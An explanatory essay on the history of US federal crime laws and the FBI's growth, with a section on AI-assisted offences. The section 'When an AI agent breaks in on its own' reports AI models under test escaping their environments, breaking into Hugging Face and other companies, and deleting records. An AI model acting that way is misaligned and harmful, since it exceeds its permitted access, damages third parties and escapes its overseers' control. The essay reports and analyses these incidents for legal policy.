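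Sumners had proposed a way to let officers pursue kidnappers across state lines without enlarging the federal police. A governor would choose state officers, the Justice Department would appoint them as federal officials for kidnapping cases, and they could then follow a gang into any state at their own state's expense. Opponents replied that appointing them would waste time and that many state constitutions forbade anyone to hold state and federal office at once. The House dropped the plan rather than risk losing the bill. The plan would have solved the St. Louis detective's problem at the bridge, but Bomar doubted that the states could ever have built the national files of fingerprints and suspects that federal investigators used. The fear that states would do less once the federal government stepped in was harder to judge, but so few of the kidnappings reported for 1931 had ended in a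 conviction that many states were already doing little.

### How rare the crime was

People feared ransom kidnapping more than its frequency warranted. Rich families bought kidnap insurance, and the *New York Times* ran a regular feature on recent cases, according to KBIA. In June 1932, one congressman told the House that gangs were kidnapping someone every two or three days. William Stafford, who said he knew Detroit and Chicago fairly well, accused him of "greatly magnifying the evils".

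Bomar searched the *New York Times* for the 28 months from the Lindbergh kidnapping to July 1934 and found 43 abductions that seemed to involve a ransom. The victim stayed in one state in 24 of them, the kidnappers crossed a state line in 10, and the other 9 reports were unclear. He put the interstate share of the clear cases at 42 per cent, but he divided 10 by 24 instead of 34, and the correct figure is 29 per cent. The *Times* missed many local cases, so the true share was probably lower. Federal agents investigated about 26 interstate kidnappings in the Act's first 23 months, or roughly one a month in a country of 125 million people.

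The law could have been worthwhile even though interstate cases were rare. Local police were most helpless in those cases, and the law added little burden if agents seldom had to use it. But the rarity of these cases weakens the claim that a national emergency required a new federal crime.

### Presuming that a line had been crossed

The federal kidnapping Act had a practical flaw. When a kidnapper drove off with his victim, nobody knew whether he had left the state and so committed a federal crime. In May 1934 Congress amended the Act to presume that the kidnapper had taken the victim across a state or national border if the victim was still missing after seven days (U.S. Congress, 1934). The Senate had wanted three days. A defendant could rebut the presumption with evidence.

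Bomar criticized this presumption. If police found the victim in another state, the prosecutor could prove the crossing without it. He needed it only when the victim came back within the state or never came back, and a crossing was least likely when the victim came back within the state. A week's absence was weak evidence of a crossing. Kidnappers held June Robles, a young girl, for 19 days, and searchers found her chained up about ten miles from home.

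The presumption could also be harsh on defendants. An innocent man would not know where the victim had been and would need an alibi for a whole week. A guilty man who had stayed within the state could prove it only by admitting to the kidnapping, for which the state could then try him. The presumption was also easy to mock because it was so artificial. Time's *Ex Parte Snatch* reported a mock judgment by a lawyer called Cowan, in which a student at a college ten miles from a state line kidnaps his rival for class president and keeps him for seven days.

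Bomar guessed that the presumption's real purpose was to let federal agents start work early, though he noted that in most important cases they had been starting at once anyway. It survives in that role, with a waiting time that is now 24 hours. The U.S. Department of Justice's *24 Hours Rebuttable Presumption* explains that Congress added the rule to give the FBI jurisdiction to investigate. In a trial for interstate kidnapping, the prosecutor still has to prove that the journey took place. This answers most of Bomar's objections, because the presumption lets agents investigate but doesn't allow a jury to convict without that proof.

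### Dillinger and the sheriff's car

By early 1934 John Dillinger was the best-known bank robber in the country. According to Mannheimer, he had robbed at least ten banks between May and October 1933, and none of the robberies was a federal crime. On 3 March 1934 he broke out of the county jail at Crown Point, Indiana, where he was awaiting trial for the murder of a policeman, and drove away in the sheriff's car. On his way to Chicago he took the stolen car into Illinois, which violated the Dyer Act and finally gave the Bureau a case against him.

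Homer Cummings, Franklin Roosevelt's Attorney General, said in a May 1934 radio address, *How the Government Battles Organized Lawlessness*, that as far as his department could find out, the stolen car was the only federal offence Dillinger had committed.

Dillinger already faced a murder charge, so the maximum five-year sentence for driving a stolen car across a state line added little. The charge mattered because it let the Bureau's agents pursue him in any state. They had that authority only because the car he escaped in happened to be stolen. If a friend had met him outside the jail with a car that wasn't stolen, he could have driven to the same hiding place in Chicago without committing a federal crime. The Bureau's agents shot him dead in Chicago in July 1934.

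### Cummings's laws of 1934

Cummings used the address to promote a programme of new federal crimes, and Roosevelt signed the first of them into law within a week. Most of the main crimes rested on the Commerce Clause, but some did not require anyone to travel.

| Law and date (1934) | What it punished | What made the crime federal |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 18 May | Threatening to kill, injure or kidnap someone in order to get money, by any means other than the post | The threat crossed a state or national border |
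| Bank robbery, 18 May | Taking a bank's money by force or fear | The bank operated under federal law or belonged to the Federal Reserve System |
| Flight, 18 May | Leaving a state to avoid prosecution for certain violent felonies, or to avoid testifying about a felony | The fugitive crossed a border |
| Federal officers, 18 May | Killing or assaulting a federal officer | The officer was on federal duty |
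| Stolen property, 22 May | Knowingly transporting stolen goods, securities or money worth $5,000 or more | The property crossed a border |
| Racketeering, 18 June | Extorting money or property by force or threats | The conduct affected interstate trade |
| Firearms, 26 June | Making or transferring machine guns and short-barrelled guns without registering them and paying a tax | Congress's power to tax, and its power over interstate shipments |

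The *National Stolen Property Act* (1934) extended the Dyer Act most directly. It doubled the maximum sentence to ten years and covered property taken by fraud as well as by theft, along with forged securities and counterfeit money. The $5,000 threshold was high for the time, at five times the value of the Omaha car, and kept petty thieves out of federal court.

Congress needed two laws against extortion because threats could be sent by mail or by other means. In 1926 the Supreme Court had ruled that the old mail fraud statute did not cover blackmail, because blackmail relies on threats rather than deception. In July 1932 Congress made it a crime to mail a demand for ransom or a threat to kidnap. That law rested on the federal power over the mail, so it covered even a letter from one St. Louis address to another. The Senate also provided for threats mailed from abroad, allowing the writer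 to be tried where the letter arrived, but this did nothing to bring him there. The 1934 law covered threats made by telephone, telegram, radio or any other means, but only if the message crossed a border. It is the least tied to cars of all these measures, because the offender could commit the crime without leaving home.

Bank robbery was the crime most closely associated with fast cars and state lines, but the 1934 federal law against it did not require prosecutors to prove that robbers had used a car or crossed a state line. *A Note on the Racketeering, Bank Robbery, and "Kick-Back" Laws*, published the same year, described robbers in the Middle West who raided small-town banks, outran the local police and divided the money in another state. These raids were the reason for federal action, but its legal basis was that Congress had created the federal banking system and could protect the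 banks in it.

The Senate's bill would also have made it a federal crime to cheat a bank or break into one. Sumners, still trying to limit federal power to what was necessary, had his committee narrow the bill to robbery by force or fear. The law did not cover banks with no federal connection, however far the robbers drove.

The racketeering law responded to gangs that used threats to take payments from small businesses. In the New York live poultry trade, dealers and union leaders had colluded to divide up the retailers and charge them a cent on every pound sold. Prosecutors had convicted 61 people under the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against monopolies, but the scheme continued. The Sherman Act required proof of a conspiracy or monopoly and allowed at most a year in prison. The new law allowed ten years and could be used against one person acting alone. Trade unions feared that hostile prosecutors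 would use it against strikes, so Congress exempted genuine wage payments and required the Attorney General to approve each prosecution.

The Anti-Racketeering Act of 1934 had the loosest jurisdictional element in the programme, since the extortion had only to be connected with something "in any way or in any degree affecting" interstate trade. Courts at the time generally required a direct or substantial effect, and the 1934 article made no prediction about whether they would accept a weaker connection in the trial of a single extortionist.

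For firearms, the administration turned to taxation. The Act taxed the making and transfer of the weapons it covered and required owners to register them, a method Congress had already used for narcotics. *National Firearms Act*, from the federal firearms agency ATF, describes the law as a use of the taxing power with an underlying purpose unrelated to revenue. Cummings had wanted to include all concealable guns. Legislators left out ordinary pistols because, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Taxation and Regulation of Firearms*, a citizen might need one for protection, whereas only a law officer had any use for a machine gun.

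### How the opposition faded

In 1929 Franklin Roosevelt, then governor of New York, warned his fellow governors that Washington was stretching its power over interstate commerce "almost to the breaking point", and said each state should decide for itself what counted as a crime. In January 1934, as president, he called on "the strong arm of Government" to suppress banditry and kidnapping.

Congress had changed its mind nearly as quickly. Mannheimer found that in 1932 members of both parties spoke against the kidnapping bill on constitutional grounds, and one predicted that the same reasoning would eventually make every felony a federal crime. Two years later Senator William King of Utah was almost alone in objecting. He complained that Congress was replacing the states' criminal codes with a federal one, then let the bills pass by unanimous consent. In the House, Stephen Young of Ohio ridiculed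 Cummings's unsupported claim that the underworld had more armed men than the Army and Navy, but he voted for the bills. The states hardly resisted. When a senator wrote to all 48 governors about the programme, 34 of the 36 who replied were in favour.

Part of the explanation is the Depression, which had made people readier to accept all kinds of federal action. Cummings also took care to say that the new laws supplemented state laws and did not replace them. Businesses challenged Roosevelt's economic laws in court and for some years often won, but bank robbers and kidnappers had no comparable organisation to pay for test cases, and the older precedents were against them anyway. Cummings later wrote that after the Mann and Dyer Acts the only real question was one of "policy and necessity". When the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed these precedents in 1937, it listed stolen cars and kidnapped people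 alongside diseased plants and liquor.

In September 1937 Anthony Chebatoris and a partner tried to rob a bank in Midland, Michigan. The robbery failed, a bystander died of a gunshot wound, and police caught Chebatoris a few hundred yards away. He had not crossed a state line, but the bank belonged to the Federal Reserve System, so a federal court tried him. Michigan had abolished the death penalty for murder in 1846, but the federal government hanged him there in July 1938. Governor Frank Murphy had asked Roosevelt to spare him or at least move the execution to another state, but conceded in the same letter that the federal government had every right to carry it out.

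## Whether AI-assisted offences need new criminal laws

When Leonidas Dyer introduced his bill in 1919, a man who drove a stolen car out of Missouri had broken no federal law. Today, a scammer in Cambodia who cheats someone in Iowa out of $100,000 has almost certainly committed a federal crime, whether he typed the messages himself or used an AI system to write them. Federal prosecutors can choose among laws on wire fraud, computer fraud and identity theft, all decades older than ChatGPT.

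| Law | What the prosecutor must prove | What makes the crime federal | Usual maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud, 18 U.S.C. 1343 | The defendant took part in a scheme to get money or property by deception, and meant to defraud | An electronic message in interstate or foreign commerce | 20 years |
| Computer fraud, 18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(2) | The defendant intentionally entered a computer without authorisation and obtained information | The computer's use in interstate or foreign commerce, or its effect on it | 1 year, or 5 if he did it for gain or to further another crime |
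| Identity theft, 18 U.S.C. 1028(a)(7) | The defendant knowingly used another person's identifying details to commit a crime | An effect on interstate or foreign commerce | 5 years, or 15 if he gained $1,000 or more in a year |

### The Iowa victim's case

Congress passed the wire fraud law in 1952, copying the much older mail fraud law. According to the Justice Department's *18 U.S.C. 1343—Elements of Wire Fraud*, courts treat the two as identical except for the means of communication. In an investment fraud, the fake trading platform and profits are the deception, and the scammer's demand for further payments is good evidence that he meant to cheat.

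The U.S. Code's *Fraud by wire, radio, or television* (2023) covers anyone who "transmits or causes to be transmitted" a message to carry out a scheme to defraud. Someone who sets an AI system to message a list of phone numbers has caused those messages to be transmitted, even if he never read the ones that won the victim's trust.

The law also covers frauds in which the victim gets something in return. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *15.35 Wire Fraud (18 U.S.C. § 1343)*, cites the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Kousisis v. United States*, which held that tricking someone into a contract that costs her money is enough, even if the fraudster never meant her to end up poorer overall. This would help against a business like the Chinese studio whose dating apps passed off AI personas as people, because its customers received conversations, but not with the people the studio had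 promised.

Identity theft law applies if the scammer pretends to be a real person, as in a video where a celebrity seems to recommend an investment or a call in the cloned voice of a victim's grandson. Both use that person's name without permission, and since 1998 the law's list of identifying details has included a "voice print". The law does not cover cases where the person is invented, such as the attractive stranger who starts most romance scams, but wire fraud law does.

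The main hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or CFAA. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* lists seven kinds of conduct that the Act forbids, including theft of information and computer-based fraud. Another part of the Act covers threats to damage a computer or release stolen data, so it applies to the criminal who used Claude Code against 17 organisations and then demanded money from them. He chose to attack them, and the Act applies regardless of the tool he used.

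### A message almost always crosses a border

Unlike a kidnapper's drive over a state line, an online fraud leaves a record of the crossing. A message from Cambodia to Iowa is a foreign communication. Even if the fraudster lives on the victim's street, his messages and the bank transfer will probably pass through a server in another state. He need not know the route, as long as he could reasonably have foreseen the use of interstate wires. The prosecutor must show that at least one message crossed a state or national border, but the company that carried it can usually supply the proof.

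The CFAA's jurisdictional element is even easier to meet because it depends on the computer, not the message, and almost any computer connected to the internet qualifies. *Prosecuting Computer Crimes*, a Justice Department manual, explains that the law's earlier wording did not clearly cover Americans who attacked computers abroad, or foreigners who attacked another foreign country through American machines. In 2001 Congress extended the law to computers outside the United States that affect US commerce or communications.

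These laws reach the Cambodian scammer because his victim, her bank and some of the messages were in the United States. They would be harder to use if the victim lived in Indonesia and the only American involvement was a model hosted in the United States that wrote the messages. The federal appeals court in New York has held that American wires must be a core part of the scheme, and whether using the model to write the messages would count is unsettled. The Justice Department may see little reason to bring such a case when no American has lost money.

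The obstacle in the Cambodian case is extradition, not criminal law, because the United States does not have the defendant. TRAC's *Fraud by wire, radio, or television*, which draws on federal prosecution records, counts 1,380 wire fraud convictions in roughly the first half of the fiscal year that began in October 2025. At that rate, a full year would bring fewer than three convictions for every thousand complaints the FBI received in 2025. The comparison is crude, since one offender can cause hundreds of complaints and many convictions are for frauds that did not involve the internet. But the wire fraud law is so broad that its wording is unlikely to explain such a low rate.

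### What Congress and the states have added

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, created the clearest new federal crime. It punishes anyone who knowingly publishes intimate images of an identifiable person, including realistic fakes, without consent. The maximum sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if a child. Since May 2026, websites that host users' posts have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

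Federal law lacked a crime for cases like posting a fake nude picture of a former girlfriend. Someone who does this usually takes no money and breaks into no computer, so neither wire fraud nor the CFAA applies. Many state "revenge porn" laws covered only genuine pictures.

Congress has mostly left fraud law unchanged. In November 2025 Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn proposed higher maximum penalties for mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering committed with AI. The Trump administration's October 2026 proposal would apply whether or not AI was used. It would set mandatory minimum sentences for fraud against federal benefits programmes, as Talcott (2026) reported in *Trump administration presses Congress for anti-fraud legislation*. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

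Other bills address AI imitation. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act on 18 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Judiciary Committee Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026). The bill would give people a federal right to sue over AI replicas of their voice and likeness. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reports that platforms could owe up to $750,000 per work. A right to sue would help a singer whose voice is faked on a record more than a fraud victim whose savings have gone to Cambodia. In July, Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna reintroduced a bill against campaign advertisements that use AI to misrepresent a candidate. Thirty states already had similar laws, according to IANS's *Bill Targets Fraudulent AI Political Ads* (2026).

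The White House has tried to stop the states from going further. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) describes states passing more of them six months later. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill to override state AI laws for three years. The dispute was still going on in late November, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center had opposed every such move since the order. The group is right that a president cannot repeal a state law by order, since only Congress or a court can set one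 aside.

Cummings's 1934 laws added to state laws. A federal override now would displace state AI laws, and the effect would be greatest for synthetic media, where the states have done more than Congress. States could probably still prosecute ordinary fraud, since their laws against theft and deception do not mention AI.

The administration seems to think existing federal law covers hackers who use AI. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, creates no offence and tells the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the three laws in the table against people who use AI to enter or damage computers illegally. That priority does not cover scammers who use AI only to talk to their victims, although such fraud causes far greater reported losses than hacking.

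### A longer sentence for using AI

The argument for a penalty like the one Lieu and Dunn propose is that AI lets one person cheat thousands, in languages he does not speak, at almost no cost, so a sentence designed for telephone fraud may be too light. A separate offence would also make prosecutors record when AI was involved, which would give better figures than the FBI's count of complaints that happen to mention it.

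Federal sentences already reflect most of what AI adds to fraud. The sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms for fraud when the offender steals more money, has more victims, uses sophisticated methods or runs much of the scheme from abroad. An offender who cheats a thousand people with AI therefore faces a much longer term than one who cheats ten without it. Few people reach the existing maximum of 20 years, and raising it will not deter offenders who expect never to be arrested.

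The harder problem is deciding what counts as using AI. A law written for today's chatbots could go out of date, as the Dyer Act did in *McBoyle*, when its list of vehicles did not cover a stolen aeroplane. But AI is now part of ordinary email, search and translation software, so under a broad definition a fraudster who let his phone correct his spelling could face the same extra years as one who used AI to run thousands of conversations at once. If nearly every fraud qualified, the law would in effect raise sentences for fraud in general.

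Some lawyers object to any law written for one technology. The International Center for Law & Economics' *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap* quotes the legal scholar Greg Dickinson, who writes that technological breakthroughs "provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation", and that the resulting rules displace older and better principles. The centre's own example is the CFAA, a 1980s law that courts now have to apply to shopping software.

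The Take It Down Act shows that a law can name AI without much risk of leaving a loophole for new software, because its definition of a fake covers images made with AI "or any other computer-generated or technological means". It also punishes a harm that no federal law had covered. Fraud is already a crime, so instead of adding a penalty for using AI, Congress could reach the same offenders by basing the penalty on how many people they approached, much as the 1934 law on stolen property used the value of the goods.

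### When an AI agent breaks in on its own

Existing law is much weaker when nobody meant to commit a crime. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes about 17,000 actions in under two days, with safeguards that OpenAI had deliberately reduced for the test. Anthropic then found four incidents in which Claude models had entered outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the environment was set up wrongly. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, and deleted some of its records. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked a company during testing, and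 The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

A human tester who did this on purpose would probably face prosecution, and so might his employer. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the accounts of the Hugging Face attack, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. But under federal law, a company is guilty of a crime because one of its people committed it. An AI agent is not a person a court can convict, and the people running these tests did not know that it had left the exercise.

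The CFAA forbids *intentional* access without authorisation. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who once led the department's cybersecurity unit, said in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that he would not consider charges over these incidents under the current Act.

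Cohen and colleagues are more open to liability under the Act. Section 1030(a)(5)(B) punishes someone who recklessly causes damage, and they argue that it is reckless to switch off a powerful model's safeguards while leaving it a route to the internet. But the section also requires that the defendant "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization", so recklessness about the access itself is not enough.

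Their precedents have the same weakness. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. He had not meant to do that damage, but he had designed the program to get into other people's machines, and an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. In a 2021 case, owners sued Porsche over a remote software update that had damaged their cars. Porsche did not intend the damage, but it did intend to send the update. By contrast, OpenAI says it meant its models to stay inside the test.

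Repeated incidents could change this. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, told Johnson that only the first company could plausibly say it had not known what its agents might do. California alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, which would make it hard for the company to plead ignorance. Even so, knowing that a test may go wrong is not the same as intending a particular break-in. A jury could find the company reckless, but the federal hacking law does not punish reckless access.

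Legislators could create an offence of recklessly releasing a system that breaks into computers. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the possibility for Britain, whose hacking law dates from 1990. Congress took a similar approach to pollution in the Clean Water Act, which punishes companies and managers for negligent spills as well as deliberate ones. A new offence might discourage safety work, because developers test models without safeguards to find out how dangerous they are, and some might test less if they risked prison. Limiting the offence to testing on an internet-connected system without proper monitoring would avoid much of this problem, because a careful laboratory can isolate its machines.

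The gap matters less for ordinary criminals, who do intend the crime. A hacker who tells an agent to steal a company's files is as guilty as if he had stolen them himself. He may claim that he only asked for a security test and that the agent went too far. If his instructions to the agent were saved, they will usually show whether that is true.

It can also be unclear whose permission an agent needs. In March 2026 a federal court barred the AI company Perplexity from using its browser agent to shop on Amazon with customers' consent but not Amazon's. An appeals court suspended the order. Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026) concludes that the result may depend on whether the customer's own device or the AI company contacts the website. This uncertainty doesn't help burglars, but it is a reason not to create a broad new hacking crime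 that could criminalise anyone whose software ignores a website's terms.

### Holding the supplier responsible

Congress did not hold carmakers criminally liable when bank robbers used their cars. Under the ordinary rules on accomplices, a supplier is guilty only if it knows about the crime and intends to help. Someone who sells an AI tool built for writing phishing emails easily meets that test, but a company whose general-purpose chatbot is used by a few criminals among hundreds of millions of people does not.

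A supplier's legal position changes once it knows which account belongs to the criminal. A developer that found a romance scam on its servers and kept selling to the gang behind it would be in real danger of prosecution. Publishers of open-weight models rarely face this choice because they cannot see who is using their files. A rule based only on knowledge rewards companies that do not look for misuse, since every misuse report that Anthropic or OpenAI publishes is evidence of what the company knew. Making suppliers liable for failing to take reasonable care would remove that reward.

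For now, the states are relying on civil suits. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm to users and the public. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten counts, including negligence and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. California sued in November over the Hugging Face attack. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing, and wants fines and a court order. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory shares. An earlier private suit alleged that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct, and the company called it meritless, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI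 lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

Civil law suits these cases better than criminal law does, since negligence requires no guilty mind and a nuisance claim concerns danger to the public. It also gives a fraud victim who will never find the scammer someone else to sue, because the developer can be found and has money. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft bill, proposed by a House Democrat in October 2026, that would make such claims against developers easier.

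A victim would still have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused her loss. The developer could argue that the fraudster would have defrauded her without its model, since he usually has other tools, such as another company's model, an open-weight model on his own computer, or the forced labour that the scam centres used before. A company whose agent broke into Hugging Face has no such defence, because no criminal acted between its decision and the damage.

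## How the Bureau grew, and what it achieved

When Congress passed the Dyer Act in 1919, it did not decide who should enforce it. According to Richman and Seo's *How Federalism Built the FBI*, the closest any legislator came was to remark that federal grand juries could now investigate interstate car thefts. Two months after the Act passed, an insurers' detective agency wrote to the Attorney General asking how a policeman should make an arrest under it. An insurance man offered to work as a federal agent without pay. The insurers who circulated the national list of stolen cars thought the job belonged to the US Marshals, who serve the federal courts, and complained of "laxity" when little happened.

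The Bureau of Investigation took on interstate car theft partly because it had spare capacity. It had grown to more than 300 agents while enforcing the Mann Act, and had then spent the First World War looking for spies and draft evaders. By 1921, according to the FBI's own history, it was back to investigating the few federal crimes that existed in peacetime. That year E. L. Rickards, who managed the insurers' list, and an official of the Chicago Crime Commission met William Burns, the Bureau's chief, and his assistant, J. Edgar Hoover. The four agreed that the insurers would collect reports of stolen cars and teach investigators how to recognise them, local police would report suspicious cars they saw on patrol, and the Bureau would make the inquiries in other states.

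### How car theft became the Bureau's main work

The first figures on the law's results came from the car dealers' association, which had supported it. The Omaha Bee's *159 Convictions in Year Under Dyer Auto Theft Law* (1921) reported 272 arrests in the first year and prison terms averaging about 16 months for those convicted. Detroit had 30 arrests and 29 convictions. John Kinnane, the federal prosecutor there, said his cases had broken up gangs that ground the numbers off stolen cars and stamped on new ones. One gang stole Cadillacs in Detroit, took them to an eastern port and shipped them to Norway, a scheme that no single city's police could have followed from start to finish.

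*Dyer Anti-theft Law Brings About Numerous Arrests*, an undated newspaper item probably from the early 1920s, credits the Bureau with 2,773 arrests, 1,113 convictions and 2,120 recovered cars. It dates the law to October 1920, a year too late, so its other figures may also be wrong. Even if they are right, the Bureau accounted for a small share of recoveries. An insurance agent counted 43,664 stolen cars recovered in 1921 alone, about twenty times the Bureau's total. KSAT's *The Model T, car thefts and the FBI* (2019) puts federal recoveries over the Act's first two decades at more than 56,000, which is fewer cars than thieves took in 1921.

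Local police also supplied nearly all of these cases. In 1927 a constable in Martinsburg, West Virginia, found an abandoned car with Florida plates and wrote to the Justice Department. The note reached Hoover, by then the Bureau's director, who promised his agents' full attention. Many forces already had standing instructions to contact the Bureau whenever they recovered a car from another state.

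The police had good reasons to hand these cases to the Bureau. State theft law usually required prosecutors to prove that the defendant meant to keep the car for good, which ruled out joyriders. The Dyer Act had no such requirement. A state trying the case itself would also have had to pay for extradition and bring in witnesses from elsewhere. The Bureau could ask its office near the owner's home to interview him and send the results to the office near the arrest. Sometimes it then gave the finished case back. Hoover wrote in 1929 that state courts tried some of these defendants, particularly when local people took an interest or the witnesses lived nearby.

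Dyer Act cases accounted for 44 per cent of the Bureau's convictions in 1922 and 54 per cent (2,123 of 3,950) in 1929, when the Mann Act accounted for only 457. Burns told a House committee in 1922 that the states were shifting their responsibilities on to the federal government, a complaint Attorney General Mitchell repeated about kidnapping ten years later. Hoover welcomed the extra work. In 1926 he read the House committee that set his budget a report in which car insurers said the Bureau "is serving the public 100 per cent". The insurers were not neutral, since they had lobbied for the law, supplied many of the cases and saved money on every car that was recovered.

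The Bureau did much worse when local authorities were part of the problem. In the spring of 1923 the Osage Tribal Council in Oklahoma asked the Justice Department to investigate a series of murders of its members. Burns's agents made half-hearted inquiries, largely at the tribe's expense. Hoover continued the investigation, but Richman and Seo consider his effort inadequate too. The case was difficult, and some local officials were complicit in the killings. Corrupt sheriffs were one of the best arguments for having federal investigators, but the Bureau had little incentive to pursue them because it relied on local police for most of its cases.

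Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, also tested federal policing without local help. The Treasury Department enforced it for most of that time. *Prohibition Cases*, a newspaper item based on Justice Department figures, gives 41,100 federal convictions for the year to June 1929, while a press cable, *Prohibition Evaders*, gives 47,100. Either figure is more than ten times the number of convictions the Bureau obtained. But many local police would not help federal agents arrest people for selling alcohol, which remained widely available. Conley (1971), in *The New Deal's Response to Crime*, argues that the ban damaged relations between federal and local authorities more than any earlier crime law. The Bureau had the advantage of enforcing a law against something almost everyone wanted stopped.

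### One fingerprint card, from arrest to match

The Bureau's help with stolen cars was useful only to police who had found one, but its fingerprint file was useful after almost any arrest. Fingerprints could identify an offender even if he had changed his name when he moved to another state.

The police and the Justice Department took nearly twenty years to agree on a single collection of fingerprint cards. The department started one in 1905. To save money, it later moved the cards to the federal prison at Leavenworth, Kansas, where convicts looked after them. Police chiefs did not trust convicts with the records, so they built their own collection and refused to share it. In 1924 Congress had the two merged in Washington under the Bureau, in what became its Identification Division.

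Suppose police in Buffalo arrest a burglar in 1930 and he gives a false name. An officer rolls his inked fingers onto a card, adds his description and the charge, and mails the card to the Bureau in Washington. An examiner there has to find out whether any of about two million cards on file has the same prints. Comparing them one by one would take months, so the examiner first converts the ten patterns into a code that shows where matching cards would be filed.

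The method, called the Henry system after the police official Edward Henry, came from British India. Fingerprints form loops, arches or whorls, and the examiner first scores only the whorls. The fingers are numbered from the right thumb (1) to the right little finger (5), then from the left thumb (6) to the left little finger (10). A whorl on finger 1 or 2 scores 16, on 3 or 4 it scores 8, on 5 or 6 it scores 4, on 7 or 8 it scores 2, and on 9 or 10 it scores 1. The examiner adds up the scores for the even-numbered fingers and adds one, then does the same for the odd-numbered fingers.

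If the burglar has whorls on his right index, middle and ring fingers, his even score is 16 + 8 + 1 = 25 and his odd score is 8 + 1 = 9. The examiner goes to the cards marked 25 over 9. Each score ranges from 1 to 32, so the system has 32 × 32 = 1,024 groups. With two million cards, the average group has roughly 2,000, although some groups are much larger because many people have no whorls. The examiner narrows the search by the type of each loop and the number of ridges it contains, then compares the small stack of remaining cards by eye, looking for places where the ridges end or fork.

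One of them might be a card taken in Kansas City four years earlier under a different name. The Bureau sends the man's record to the Buffalo police, and if the Kansas City police still want him, it tells them where he is. Without the file, the Buffalo police would probably have treated him as a first offender, and the Kansas City police would never have heard of the arrest.

The fingerprint system required no officer to act outside his own city and no state to change its criminal law. But it worked only if police forces chose to send their cards, and the post was slow enough that a man on bail could be gone before the answer came. It was also much better at identifying someone in custody than at finding a suspect. A burglar who left one print on a window was hard to trace, because cards were filed by the prints of all ten fingers.

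Police around the country were sending in cards by 1926. According to Automobile and American Life, the file grew from just over 800,000 records to more than two million by the end of the decade. In a September 1934 speech, Attorney General Cummings put it at more than 4.5 million, compared with about 500,000 at Scotland Yard (Department of Justice, 1934). The United States had about three times as many people as England and Wales, so its file was nearly three times as large per head. Cummings gave no figure for how often the file identified anyone, and its size is a poor measure of that.

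### Crime returns, a laboratory and a school

The Bureau took over the police chiefs' crime statistics in September 1930 and published them as *Uniform Crime Reports*. Cities had counted crimes in different ways, so the same crime could be recorded as robbery in one city and theft in another. Each police force now sorted the crimes it knew about into the same seven classes (homicide, rape, robbery, serious assault, burglary, theft and car theft) and sent in monthly totals. Police chiefs could now compare their cities with others. But taking part was voluntary, the returns covered only crimes that the police knew about, and they did not include kidnapping, which would soon do most to enlarge the Bureau's powers.

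The Bureau opened its laboratory in 1932. According to the FBI's history, it began purely as a research facility, then built up reference collections of guns, watermarks, typefaces and tyre treads. A county sheriff could hardly keep samples of every tread on the market, but could send a plaster cast of a tyre track to the laboratory, which examined evidence for state and local police as well as for federal agents. Also in 1932, the Bureau began publishing *Fugitives Wanted by Police*, later the *FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin*, which circulated details of wanted people to forces across the country.

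The Bureau took on police training last. Only a few states and cities gave their police formal instruction, and Cummings called a national crime conference, which recommended a training centre in Washington. Time quoted Lewis Valentine, the New York police commissioner, as saying of the conference, "The papers were interesting, but to a practical policeman they didn't mean much." The academy opened in 1935 and taught investigative methods to officers who then returned to their own forces. New York had its own detectives and training, so Valentine had less to gain from Washington than a small sheriff's office did.

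These services explain much of how the Bureau expanded in a country that distrusted national police. Richman and Seo argue that it made itself indispensable to local forces without taking over their work, and that this strengthened city and county police and reduced the states' influence over them. Cummings also tried to ease that distrust, telling the same audience in 1934 that law enforcement must remain mostly a local concern.

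### Guns, arrests and clerks

Bureau agents had no general power to make arrests or carry guns until Congress granted it in 1934. They often had to bring a marshal or a local policeman to make an arrest, although the people they sought could be dangerous. In 1925 a car thief murdered Edwin Shanahan, the first agent to die on duty. In June 1933 gunmen at the Kansas City railway station killed four officers, one of them a Bureau agent, and the prisoner they were escorting.

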